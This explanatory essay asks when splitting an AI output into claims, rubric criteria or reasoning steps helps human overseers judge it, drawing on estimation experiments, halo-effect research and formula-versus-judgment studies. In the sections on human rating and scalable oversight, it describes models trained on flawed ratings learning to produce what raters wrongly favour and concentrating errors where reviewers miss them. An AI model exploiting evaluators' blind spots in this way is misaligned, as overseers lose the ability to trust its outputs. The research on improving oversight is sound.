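# When breaking an AI output into parts helps or harms human evaluators

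## Judging an AI answer in parts or as a whole

In holistic judgment, an evaluator considers the whole AI output and gives it one verdict or score. In decomposed judgment, the evaluator divides the output into parts, gives each part a verdict, and combines those verdicts by a stated rule or in a final decision. Teachers mark essays both ways, and hiring panels and referees of scientific papers face the same choice. With AI, the evaluator is often an overseer, someone whose judgment decides whether others accept the output, reject it, score it or train a model on it. The practical question is when dividing an output into parts brings an overseer closer to the correct verdict, and when it leads them further from it.

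### Why people judge AI outputs

Some of the judging happens during training, when companies pay people to rate a chatbot's replies and use the ratings to improve the model. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that a contractor working on ChatGPT reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Cox that it also uses human review. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Cox also spoke to a worker for various AI companies who either chose replies at random or picked the worst one on purpose.

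Other judgments measure what a model can do. The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects, such as floor plans and animated advertisements. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the one a paid professional made and decide whether the AI's version is at least as good. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed on 15.8% of projects.

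Programmers routinely decide whether to accept work through code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change before it enters a shared program. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) studied reviewers at a large software company where AI can write code faster than people can review it. Of 322 developers who answered questions about how their reviewing had changed, 71% agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed.

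Contractors, evaluators and code reviewers find it harder to tell good work from bad when the AI knows more than they do. *Cognitive Science*, a page of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this problem systematic human error. Limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots affect the human judgments that serve as training signals. AISI assumes that each output has a real quality that someone could in theory establish, and that the model has more expertise in the task than its raters. AISI gives the example of a judge who may be unable to tell from reading a program whether it will run.

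Random errors by many judges tend to cancel out, but systematic errors don't, because they lean the same way. A model trained on judgments with systematic errors learns to produce what the judges wrongly like. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect this pressure to concentrate an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

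Scalable oversight is the general problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. Many proposed solutions use decomposed judgment, replacing one hard judgment with several easier ones. These remain mostly proposals, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. But simpler kinds of splitting are already common in fact-checking scores and marking schemes.

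### Split, check, combine

Decomposed evaluation has three steps. A person or program splits the output into parts, a judge checks each part, and a rule combines those verdicts into a verdict on the whole. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes the usual fact-checking procedure as breaking a text into claims, verifying each against outside sources, and compiling the results. It also identifies a problem with the first step, since two programs that split the same text into different numbers of claims will give it different scores.

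One way to split an output is into claims, which are statements that a judge can check as true or false on their own. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) did this with AI-written biographies. Annotators broke each biography into short statements with one piece of information each, starting from a machine-made list that they could revise. Other annotators then checked the statements against Wikipedia. Sentences would have been too coarse, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

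When an evaluation is split by quality, the judge applies each criterion in a list, called a rubric, to the whole output. The instructions for writing medical rubrics in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) show what a good rubric requires. Each criterion must have a yes-or-no answer, measure exactly one thing ("accurate and complete" is two), overlap with no other criterion and fit the particular case. Together, the criteria must cover everything a physician would care about. This last requirement is hard to meet, and *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists missing criteria among the ways rubrics fail.

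An argument can also be split by reasoning step. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematical experts spent over 500 hours judging 1,860 steps in 200 AI solutions to competition problems. A step failed if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier mistake, and a solution passed only if every step did. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct. Averaging over steps would have given the same work a middling score, so the rule for combining step judgments strongly affects the result here.

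Step-by-step checking suits mathematics because a judge can often tell immediately whether each step is correct. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that steps in open-ended work by AI agents often can't be judged individually like this. In factored evaluation, a variant of step-by-step checking, different judges each assess one step without seeing the rest.

### A ten-sentence answer about a screening test

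An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A hospital asks an AI whether it should adopt a new blood test for a disease, and the AI replies:

1. About 1 in 100 adults over 50 has the disease.
2. It often causes no symptoms until a late stage.
3. The test needs one blood sample and gives a result within a day.
4. It finds 90 of every 100 cases.
5. Of patients whose disease came to light through screening, 85% were alive five years after diagnosis.
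6. Of patients who first saw a doctor because of symptoms, 50% were alive five years after diagnosis.
7. Early treatment costs about half as much as late treatment.
8. The test costs $40 per patient.
9. Three neighbouring hospitals already use it.
10. The hospital should therefore offer the test to every patient over 50.

Suppose the test does cost $60 and the other factual statements are true, but the answer leaves out some things a hospital would want to know. It doesn't mention that 9 of every 100 people without the disease test positive, that the follow-up procedure injures some patients, or that no trial has found fewer deaths among people who were offered the test.

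Holistic judgment depends heavily on the judge's knowledge and experience. Suppose a doctor on the purchasing committee reads the answer as a whole. The figures are specific and the conclusion seems to follow, so she gives it 8 out of 10 and backs adoption. She does not look up the price, which is one detail among many. A colleague who once ran a screening programme might notice that the same ten sentences don't mention false alarms, and reject the answer without checking any of the numbers.

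A claim-by-claim judge first lists the answer's claims. She counts two in sentence 3 and sets aside sentence 10, a recommendation, which leaves ten claims. She looks each one up and finds that nine are true and one, the price, is wrong. The answer scores 0.9 and looks good if she averages the results, but it fails if every claim must pass. Either way, she knows exactly where one error is, and her list gives her no reason to think about false alarms.

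A rubric could prompt her if its author had thought to ask whether the answer gives the false-alarm rate. A judge of reasoning steps would question the "therefore" in sentence 10. The survival figures support that conclusion less than they seem to, because an earlier diagnosis starts the five-year count earlier, even if the patient would die on the same day either way.

### Precision, completeness and what only the whole has

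The claim-by-claim judge has measured factual precision, the share of an output's claims that are correct: 9 out of 10, or 0.9. Completeness is how much of what the output should contain it does contain. To measure it, someone has to write down what the answer ought to have said. Suppose the hospital's specialists list eight facts:

- how common the disease is
- how many cases the test finds
- how long a result takes
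- what early and late treatment cost
- what the test costs
- how often it gives a false alarm
- how risky the follow-up is
- whether trials found fewer deaths

The answer gets the first four right and the fifth wrong, and omits the rest, so its completeness is 4 out of 8, or 0.5.

In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) define the pair in much the same way and call them precision and recall. They build the list of required facts automatically from retrieved documents, and one version gives important facts more weight.

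A model can score high on precision and still leave out many of the facts that matter. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) tested models on explaining Formula 1 race strategy, where timing data supply a full list of the relevant facts. A model that states only one safe fact has a precision of 1.0. In the Portuguese part of the test, the most precise model, grok-4.3, scored 0.89 on precision but covered 46% of the facts that mattered.

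An emergent property is a quality of the whole output, such as coherence or a misleading impression, that no single part has. If the price in the hospital answer were corrected, a fact-checker would find every claim in it true, but a reader might still conclude that a positive result almost certainly means disease. Among 10,000 patients over 50, about 100 have the disease, and the test finds 90 of them. It also flags 9% of the other 9,900, or 891 people, so roughly ten of every eleven positive results are false alarms.

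### Agreement and correctness

Judges can agree closely and still be wrong, so agreement alone is a poor test of a way of judging. Agreement measures reliability, which is how closely the judgments of different judges, or of the same judge on two occasions, match one another. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, a judgment matches the correct answer. Suppose that a panel with all the evidence would give the hospital answer 3 out of 10. Three doctors on the committee give it 8, 8 and 9. Their marks are within a point of each other, but each is wrong by at least 5. Three other doctors give it 1, 3 and 6. They disagree much more, but their marks are wrong by less than 2 on average, and the mean of their marks is 3.3. Adding more doctors to the first group will not make its mean mark more accurate if the same omission misleads them too.

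Real agreement figures also need careful reading. Min and colleagues had pairs of annotators label a tenth of their data, and the pairs agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the AI system. This agreement is high, but the researchers also rechecked 30 statements from the search-based system PerplexityAI that annotators had labelled unsupported, and found that 10% of those labels were mistakes.

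A judge can also rank models correctly but misjudge how often they succeed. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance projects and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human judges passed it on 6.25%. That might be good enough for picking the better of two models, but it clearly isn't for deciding whether to accept the work.

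### The case for splitting and the case against

The oldest argument for splitting is that people cannot hold enough in mind at once. A chapter on intelligence analysis (CIA, 1999) puts the limit of working memory at about seven items and adds that the number of relations between items grows faster than the number of items. Four variables have 6 possible pairings, eight have 28, and the ten claims in the hospital answer have 45. The chapter quotes a 1772 letter in which Benjamin Franklin says hard decisions are hard because people can't keep every argument for and against in view at once. To remedy this, he listed the reasons in two columns over several days, weighed them, and struck out those that balanced.

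A judge who reads for an overall impression can also miss a wrong number. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) warns that scoring whole answers rewards a general match with the topic and can hide local errors in years, places or roles. Writing the parts down also shows people where they disagree. In the CIA's worked example, a couple choosing a car divide 100 percent among price, styling and other attributes, and can then see which weights they disagree about. The CIA chapter reasons from examples here, but experiments on numerical estimates test the idea more directly.

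Judging an output in parts can miss strengths and flaws that belong only to the whole. A judge who checks ten claims strictly one at a time has looked at none of the 45 pairs they form. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from AI safety research in which ten papers each offer evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. The risk looks low if the papers are read as independent evidence, but it is much higher if all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, even though each paper may be correct within the uncertainty it states. The developers who told Newman and colleagues that they now review for design and intent are also checking qualities that a line-by-line review can miss.

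Bowkis and colleagues think splitting an answer helps as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole. They call it an open question whether this is true for the research tasks that worry them most.

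## Splitting a numerical estimate: when errors shrink and when they multiply

Numerical estimates are the simplest way to test whether people judge the parts of a problem more easily than the whole. People can guess a quantity directly, or guess its components and multiply them. Researchers can then look up the correct answer in an almanac and measure each method's error exactly.

### Tobacco, Polaroid film and 66 million postcards

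Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave estimation questions to 151 students at the Wharton School. About half of each class answered the questions directly. The others answered smaller questions whose answers combined to give an estimate of the same quantity. To estimate how many Americans dropped out of high school in 1969, for example, they estimated the country's population, the percentage of people in school, the percentage of those who were in high school, and the percentage of high-school students who dropped out. Two of the researchers and another professor wrote the smaller questions without knowing the correct answers.

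Armstrong and colleagues measured the error in each estimate by taking the estimate and the correct answer and dividing the larger by the smaller. A perfect guess scores 1. If the correct answer is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both score 5, because one is five times too low and the other five times too high. Later researchers call this measure the error ratio. It can be used to compare errors on small quantities with errors on huge ones.

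The students who split did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one, where the median error ratios were almost equal (6.0 against 5.9). Splitting made almost no difference to estimates of the number of American families, which most students could guess fairly well directly. On American tobacco production, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, against 20% of the split ones. The largest gain was also on tobacco production, where in one group the median direct guess was wrong by a factor of 103 and the median split guess by a factor of about 2. The hardest question was about a radio contest that had drawn 66.5 million handwritten postcards. In another group, the median direct guess on this question was wrong by a factor of 831 and the median split guess by a factor of 148, which was much better but still too inaccurate to be useful.

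Some of the gain may have come from extra thought. The split version of the tobacco question requires fourteen numbers instead of one. In a forum discussion of *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a post about forecasting, one commenter suggests that people who split a forecast simply think about it for longer. The 1975 data give this some support. Armstrong and colleagues told one group of students to use the full fifteen minutes, whichever version they had. On film, tobacco and postcards, the errors in that group's direct estimates were at most half as large as those in a group without this instruction. The groups also differed in other ways, including the wording and order of the questions and a cash prize, so the comparison is only suggestive.

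The students also had the advantage of splits that someone else had prepared. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*, varied how much help people received on 16 questions, such as how many people American hospitals employ. One group received a complete recipe, with the parts to estimate and the arithmetic for combining them. Another received only the parts. A third listed relevant factors for themselves and estimated each one, a fourth only made the list, and a fifth had no help. In general, the more structure people received, the more accurate their answers were and the more closely they agreed. The researchers warned that in real life the estimator has to invent the recipe. Armstrong and colleagues had briefly tried this with 22 people, and those who made their own splits did worse on both questions than those who were given splits, though the differences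 were not significant.

### Ten questions that separate gains from losses

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) expected splitting to help with very large, unfamiliar numbers, which people tend to guess too low. They sorted the questions from the two earlier studies by size and uncertainty, and the results matched this expectation. On six questions of this kind from the 1988 study, splitting cut the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. On five questions from the same study with smaller answers, where people's direct guesses broadly agreed, it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

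They had done this sorting after seeing the results, so they ran a new experiment with ten questions. The 280 participants, recruited through an advertisement in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper, made 1,078 estimates. The researchers randomly assigned participants to estimate directly or follow a prepared split. Six of the correct answers had seven or more digits, and the other four had four or fewer. The error ratios below are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few wild guesses. The last column shows one error ratio divided by the other.

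| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct error ratio | Split error ratio | Error after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50 times smaller |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | 20 times smaller |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 times smaller |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 times smaller |
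| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 times smaller |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 | 1.4 times larger |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 times smaller |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.1 times larger |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 1.9 times larger |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 9.6 times larger |

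MacGregor and Armstrong describe the result for the six large quantities as "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy". They got that figure by subtracting the error ratio of the split estimate from that of the direct estimate for each question and taking the median difference, which was 19.78. But error ratios are already multiples, so they should be compared by division, which gives a geometric mean improvement of 4.7-fold across the six questions. The 458% rise in error they report for the four small quantities is also a difference. When the ratios are compared by division, splitting roughly doubled the error for those quantities.

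Five of the ten effects were statistically clear. Splitting improved the estimates for accidents, the area of the US, wheat and the coin, and worsened the estimate for Argentine immigrants.

The accident and immigrant questions show that splitting can shift a whole group of guesses. Nearly everyone who estimated accidents directly guessed far too low. The middle half of their guesses ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million, when the correct answer was 24.1 million. Among people who split the question, the middle half ran from about 1.2 million to 63 million. Splitting made the estimates less reliable, in that people disagreed with one another more, but it also made them more accurate, since they now fell on both sides of the correct answer.

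However, the error ratio of 1.86 for accidents is hard to reconcile with that spread. If a quarter of the split guesses were 1.2 million or lower and another quarter were 63 million or higher, the geometric mean of the error ratios could not be below about 2.7, even if every other guess was exactly right. The gain would then be 35-fold at best.

Splitting the estimate of the number of Argentine immigrants moved people away from a roughly correct answer. The middle half of the direct guesses ranged from about 2,000 to 20,000, which includes the true figure of 2,800. After splitting, it ranged from about 4,000 to 550,000. The median guess for one of the parts, the US population, was wrong by a factor of nearly two. People also disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total, so splitting replaced one hard question with several equally hard ones. MacGregor and Armstrong note that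 in practice anyone could look up the population.

### How errors combine

A little algebra explains both outcomes. Suppose a quantity is the product of two parts. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the errors on the two parts, measured in logarithms, add up. Let *a* and *b* be the spreads (standard deviations) of those errors, and let *r* be the correlation between them, which is positive if people who guess one part too high tend to guess the other too high as well. The spread of the error on the product is then given by

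variance = *a*² + *b*² + 2*rab*

where the variance is the square of the spread.

Suppose *a* = *b* = 0.3 in base-10 logarithms, so people are typically wrong by a factor of 2 on each part. Suppose also that when they guess the whole directly, the spread is 0.5, a factor of about 3.2. If the errors on the parts are unrelated (*r* = 0), splitting gives a variance of 0.18 and a spread of 0.42, a factor of 2.7, so it helps. If the errors are perfectly correlated (*r* = 1), the variance is 0.36 and the spread is 0.60, a factor of 4, so splitting does harm even though each part is still easier to guess than the whole. The two methods are equally accurate when *r* is about 0.39. If *r* is negative, the errors partly cancel and splitting does even better than when they are unrelated.

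For the same reason, splitting an estimate too finely can make it worse. Four parts with unrelated errors of 0.3 each also give a spread of 0.60, which is worse than guessing directly. Each added part brings its own error, so a finer split helps only if the parts become easy enough to estimate that the total error still falls.

The formula describes scatter, which is how much people's errors vary. It leaves out bias, the error that everyone shares. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of two parts that are each 20% too high, which makes the product 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If everyone makes these two mistakes, averaging a thousand split estimates still gives an answer 44% too high. Biases cancel only if they point in opposite directions. If one part is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96).

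Adding parts does not compound their errors the way multiplying them does. If two parts are each 20% too high, their sum is also 20% too high. MacGregor's *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), a later review chapter, warns that multiplicative splits are especially sensitive to correlated errors. It also advises splitting the same quantity in more than one way and reconciling the results, which can reveal errors specific to one split.

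MacGregor and Armstrong had named three conditions for successful splitting before they presented their results:

- The whole is hard to estimate.
- People make smaller relative errors on the parts than on the whole.
- The errors on different parts do not rise and fall together.

In the algebra, the conditions are a large direct error, small values of *a* and *b*, and a low *r*. The researchers measured disagreement about the parts for six of their ten questions, and found that only the wheat question met every condition. Splitting that question cut the error by a factor of 6.6. The coin and presidents questions also had parts that were easier to estimate than the whole, but people could already estimate those totals well, so splitting could help little.

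### Probabilities, software projects and stock orders

Later researchers also studied splitting for questions other than almanac ones. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) worked out how random error in a probability estimated by splitting depends on the judgments that go into it. A common way to split a probability is to condition it on a related event. For example, someone estimating the chance that a project will finish on time might first judge the chance that a key supplier delivers (50%), then the chance of finishing on time if the supplier delivers (80%) and if it does not (30%). The estimate is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 55%.

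This is a weighted average of two judgments, so their errors partly cancel unless they are perfectly correlated. If the 80% and the 30% each have an error spread of 10 percentage points and the errors are unrelated, the resulting spread in the answer is only about 7 points. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it is 10 points. A 10-point error in the judgment about the supplier shifts the answer by only 5 points. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) ran two experiments with graduate business students and 32 general-knowledge questions. They found that splitting probabilities this way made them more accurate, and more consistent when the students answered the questionnaire again.

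Forecasters also split an event into a chain of steps that must all happen, and multiply the probabilities. Critics cited in *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* argue that this reliably makes events look less likely than they are. The controlled tests the post discusses are mostly of other kinds of splitting, such as separating a sales trend from seasonal swings. The post quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found surprisingly few experiments with a control group that forecast without splitting. They say many proposals for splitting rest on faith that it must help, or on the fact that it leaves an audit trail. They also cite a warning that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra judgments tire people out.

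People who split an estimate still tend to be too sure of it. Researchers test this by measuring calibration. People are well calibrated if about 60% of the things they call 60% likely turn out to be true. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who estimated directly expected 38.9% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, and 10.9% did. Those who split expected 32.6%, and 9.0% did. The gap between confidence and success was a little narrower for those who split, but only because they were less confident. *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) also studied accuracy and calibration together. Its participants were given the US population rather than having to guess it, and they rated the parts as easier to estimate than the whole.

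Splitting projects into subtasks did not widen students' overconfident time ranges in Connolly and Dean (1997), *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks*. Advanced programming students estimated how long their whole projects and the subtasks within them would take, giving ranges as well as single figures. Almost half of the actual times fell in the outer 1% tails of the students' estimates, where hardly any should have. A procedure that got the students to set generous upper and lower limits helped.

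Evidence is mixed on whether splitting improves the central estimate for software. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen, 2004) reports that Connolly and Dean found a gain in one of two experiments, and that another researcher found professionals less accurate when they split their estimates. In Jørgensen's own study, seven teams at a large consultancy each estimated one project as a whole and another by adding up estimates for its activities. The average error was 23% for split estimates and 45% for whole-project estimates on one project, and 31% and 55% on the other.

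These averages are fragile because they come from only seven teams, and Jørgensen allowed about 90 minutes for a split estimate but 60 for a whole one. Two of the seven whole-project estimates were within 12% of the actual hours, as accurate as all but one of the split estimates. From recordings of the teams' discussions, Jørgensen concluded that accurate whole-project estimates seemed to depend on someone recalling a very similar past project. Splitting may therefore be unnecessary for a person who has seen nearly the same case before.

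*Task Decomposition and Newsvendor Decision Making* (Lee and Siemsen, 2017) reports experiments in which a seller must order stock before knowing demand, and loses money on unsold goods and on missed sales. The experiments compared direct orders with orders built from three judgments: a demand forecast, an estimate of its uncertainty, and a service level, meaning how often the seller wants to have enough stock. Splitting could improve the orders, but it lost its advantage when demand was too uncertain, because the separate judgments then contained too much random error. This complicates the idea that splitting helps most when uncertainty is high. Splitting also lost its advantage when an unsold item cost more than a missed sale, because people then set the service level too high. Adding suggested order quantities made splitting the better method more generally.

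These findings fit the algebra because the uncertainty came from different sources. The people guessing car accidents were uncertain because the total was unfamiliar, and splitting it let them estimate quantities they knew better. Lee and Siemsen's participants faced demand that was itself unpredictable, so the parts were hard to judge too.

Dividing the work between people can change the result again. In *Two Heads Are Better than One* (Park, Lee and Siemsen, 2024), one person forecast demand and another set the service level. This helped more when the task was harder, including when demand was highly uncertain, because people adjusted their decisions to offset their partner's errors. In the formula, they made *r* smaller or even negative. The benefit appeared whether the partners shared authority or one of them controlled the final decision.

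Judgment biases can also determine whether it is better to forecast a total directly or to add up forecasts of its parts. *The Sum and Its Parts* (Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas, 2016) identified two such biases by studying this choice for firms such as retailers, which need forecasts for single stores and for whole regions.

### What overseers should expect

Based on the estimation research, splitting an AI output should help evaluators when the whole is hard to judge, the parts are easier, and the evaluator does not repeat the same mistake across the parts. The wrong price in the hospital's screening answer is a good case for splitting. Few people could tell at a glance whether the whole answer deserves an 8 or a 3, but anyone with a price list can check the $40.

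Shared mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose the doctor on the purchasing committee checks every claim against the test manufacturer's brochure. Each check is easy, but if the brochure exaggerates, her verdicts will all be biased in the same direction. An overseer who trusts a confident writing style has the same problem, because every claim in the answer shares that style. The research on stock orders also suggests a drawback of factored evaluation. Judges who see only their own step can't correct for a colleague's error, though they can't copy it either.

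The analogy with numbers has an important weakness, which is that no formula turns verdicts on claims into a verdict on a text. Population divided by average family size gives the number of families, so correct parts guarantee a correct total. But a judge could be right about all ten claims in the hospital answer and still have no way to work out whether the hospital should buy the test. Yes-or-no verdicts also combine by different arithmetic from estimated quantities. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, a research report on decision aids, warns that dogmatic splitting at the expense of simplicity can produce worse conclusions than unaided judgment. That risk is greater when nobody knows how to recombine the parts correctly.

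The size of the gains will not carry over either. The largest gains came from questions where people badly misjudged numbers in the millions, and a score out of ten cannot be off by a factor of 93.

The estimation experiment closest to an overseer's job produced a much smaller gain. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) showed people a wrong answer to a factual question and asked whether it was too high or too low. After four questions, participants learned to build their own splits from facts they knew or could estimate, then did so for four more questions. Most wrote a usable split, but their accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, on a task where guessing would give 50%. Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that people who put wrong facts into their splits could end up with badly biased estimates.

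## Rating several qualities separately instead of giving one overall mark

The correct mark for an essay, a job candidate or an AI answer can't be looked up. People usually split judgments like these into separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy, completeness, reasoning and clarity. Separate ratings can make the mark more accurate by reducing the halo effect, in which one strong impression colours a person's judgment of everything else. Combining the ratings with a formula can also help, because a formula gives each quality the same weight every time, unlike people who weigh several qualities in their heads.

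### How one impression spreads

The doctor on the hospital's purchasing committee liked the answer about the screening test because its figures were specific. If she also rates it highly for completeness, even though it never mentions false alarms, her first impression has influenced that rating too. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives a business example in which investors who have just seen an impressive product demonstration are tempted to rate the company's managers favourably as well.

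Evaluators asked to rate several qualities separately may still not judge each one separately. *A review of instruments for assessing complex vocational competence* (Greatorex, Johnson and Coleman, 2017) describes a study in which examiners rated medical students' surgical skills on ten traits and also gave each student an overall grade. The rating on any single trait predicted the overall grade with 75–80% accuracy. The reviewers conclude that examiners tend to form one overall judgment instead of considering each trait.

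But ratings can also rise and fall together because the qualities themselves are related. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), people and language models scored written counterarguments on a rubric. Average scores for logic and correctness had a rank correlation of 0.92, and those for logic and focus had one of 0.85. A halo effect could produce these figures, but so could real overlap between the qualities, since a factual mistake often undermines an argument's logic.

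Halo limits how much a judge gains by averaging several ratings, because it correlates their errors. If she rates *k* qualities, each with an error spread of *s*, and *r* is again the correlation between errors, the spread of the error in the average is given by

variance = *s*² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If five ratings each have an error spread *s* of 1 point and their errors are unrelated, their average has an error spread of about 0.45 points. If the halo effect raises the correlation between errors, *r*, to 0.8, the spread is 0.92 points, so averaging five ratings is hardly better than using one. A judge might keep *r* down by rating all the answers on one quality before starting on the next. A team can give each quality to a different person.

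*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a public dispute that was settled by rating qualities separately. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they thought would be better at stopping someone from firing back. Opponents said the bullets would cause far worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which qualities of a bullet mattered, then had ballistics experts rate bullets on each: stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. Stopping power turned out to depend mostly on the width of the entry wound, and risk of injury on how deeply the bullet penetrated, so a bullet could be more effective without being more harmful. By weighting the three qualities equally, Hammond and Adelman found a bullet that had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to injure, and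 the city council accepted it.

The choice of weights probably mattered little here, because the separate ratings had already ruled out all but eight bullets. Dawes notes that every other bullet was inferior to some other bullet, and that any weighting would have picked one of those eight.

### Formulas against experts

Other research on prediction concerns the weights. In mechanical combination, a formula turns scores and ratings into a prediction, while in holistic combination, also called clinical combination, people do this by judgment. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count group discussions such as case conferences as clinical, so a committee that reaches a verdict through discussion is combining holistically.

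The psychologist Paul Meehl had reviewed the evidence in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. According to Dawes, the studies in the book showed that formulas predicted outcomes such as success in graduate school better than trained people did. By 1965 Meehl knew of only one example in which people had predicted better, and another psychologist soon disputed it.

Meehl's formulas used weights chosen to fit past cases as closely as possible. Dawes found that much cruder formulas also beat people. He predicted how teachers at the University of Oregon would rate graduate students a few years later, using the students' entrance test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their undergraduate colleges. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the teachers' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula with fitted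 weights reached 0.38 on students Dawes had not used to fit it. When he put the three measures on a common scale and added them with equal weights, the correlation was 0.48. The committee's figure is uncertain because it is based on only 23 of the 111 students, but equal weights also beat the average judge in the four other datasets he reports.

Equal weights can beat fitted ones because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance. Dawes says fitted weights need about 15 to 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal ones. By that standard, someone with a ten-criterion rubric would do better to weight the criteria equally unless they had at least 150 to 200 AI answers whose correct marks were already known.

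Dawes argued that people, including experts, are good at choosing what to look at and judging each thing, but bad at combining those judgments. His best example is a 1972 study by Einhorn, in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. All the patients later died. The overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long they had lived, but a formula that used the doctors' codings did predict survival.

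*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples of workers and students from 17 studies. The figures below are validities, or correlations between the predictions and what later happened.

| Outcome predicted | Formula | Holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
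| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula never used information that the judges lacked, and the judges often had more. For job performance, the formula's validity was more than 50% higher than the judges'. Under the strictest correction for overfitting, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the outcomes but did not reverse.

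The near tie in the last row depends on one small sample. In the original studies, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 students, in which teachers' ratings had a correlation of 0.74 and the formula 0.54. Without that sample, the judges' average in that row would fall to about 0.38.

Other reviews found smaller or less consistent gains. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Greatorex and colleagues cite a review of 13 hiring studies in which formulas did better in six and people did better in three.

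Kuncel and colleagues explain the advantage with the lens model, a theory of judgment from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A researcher fits one formula to the outcome and another to the judge's own ratings, which reveals the judge's usual weights. Past research found that judges add almost no useful insight beyond those weights. If they add none, the model gives

judge's validity = *Rₑ* × *G* × *Rₛ*

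where *Rₑ* is how well the best formula predicts the outcome, *G* is how closely the judge's usual weights reproduce that formula's predictions, and *Rₛ* is how consistently the judge applies them. Suppose *Rₑ* is 0.44, as for job performance, and *G* and *Rₛ* are both 0.8. The judge's validity is then 0.28, the same as in the table. The two values of 0.8 are invented, but they show that slightly wrong weights, applied slightly inconsistently, are enough to cause a gap of this size.

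### Was it the splitting or the formula?

Most of these studies compare ways of combining information, so they provide little evidence about splitting. The judges and the formula started from the same test scores and ratings and differed only in how they combined them. To isolate the effect of splitting, researchers also need a group that rates the parts and then gives an overall mark without a formula.

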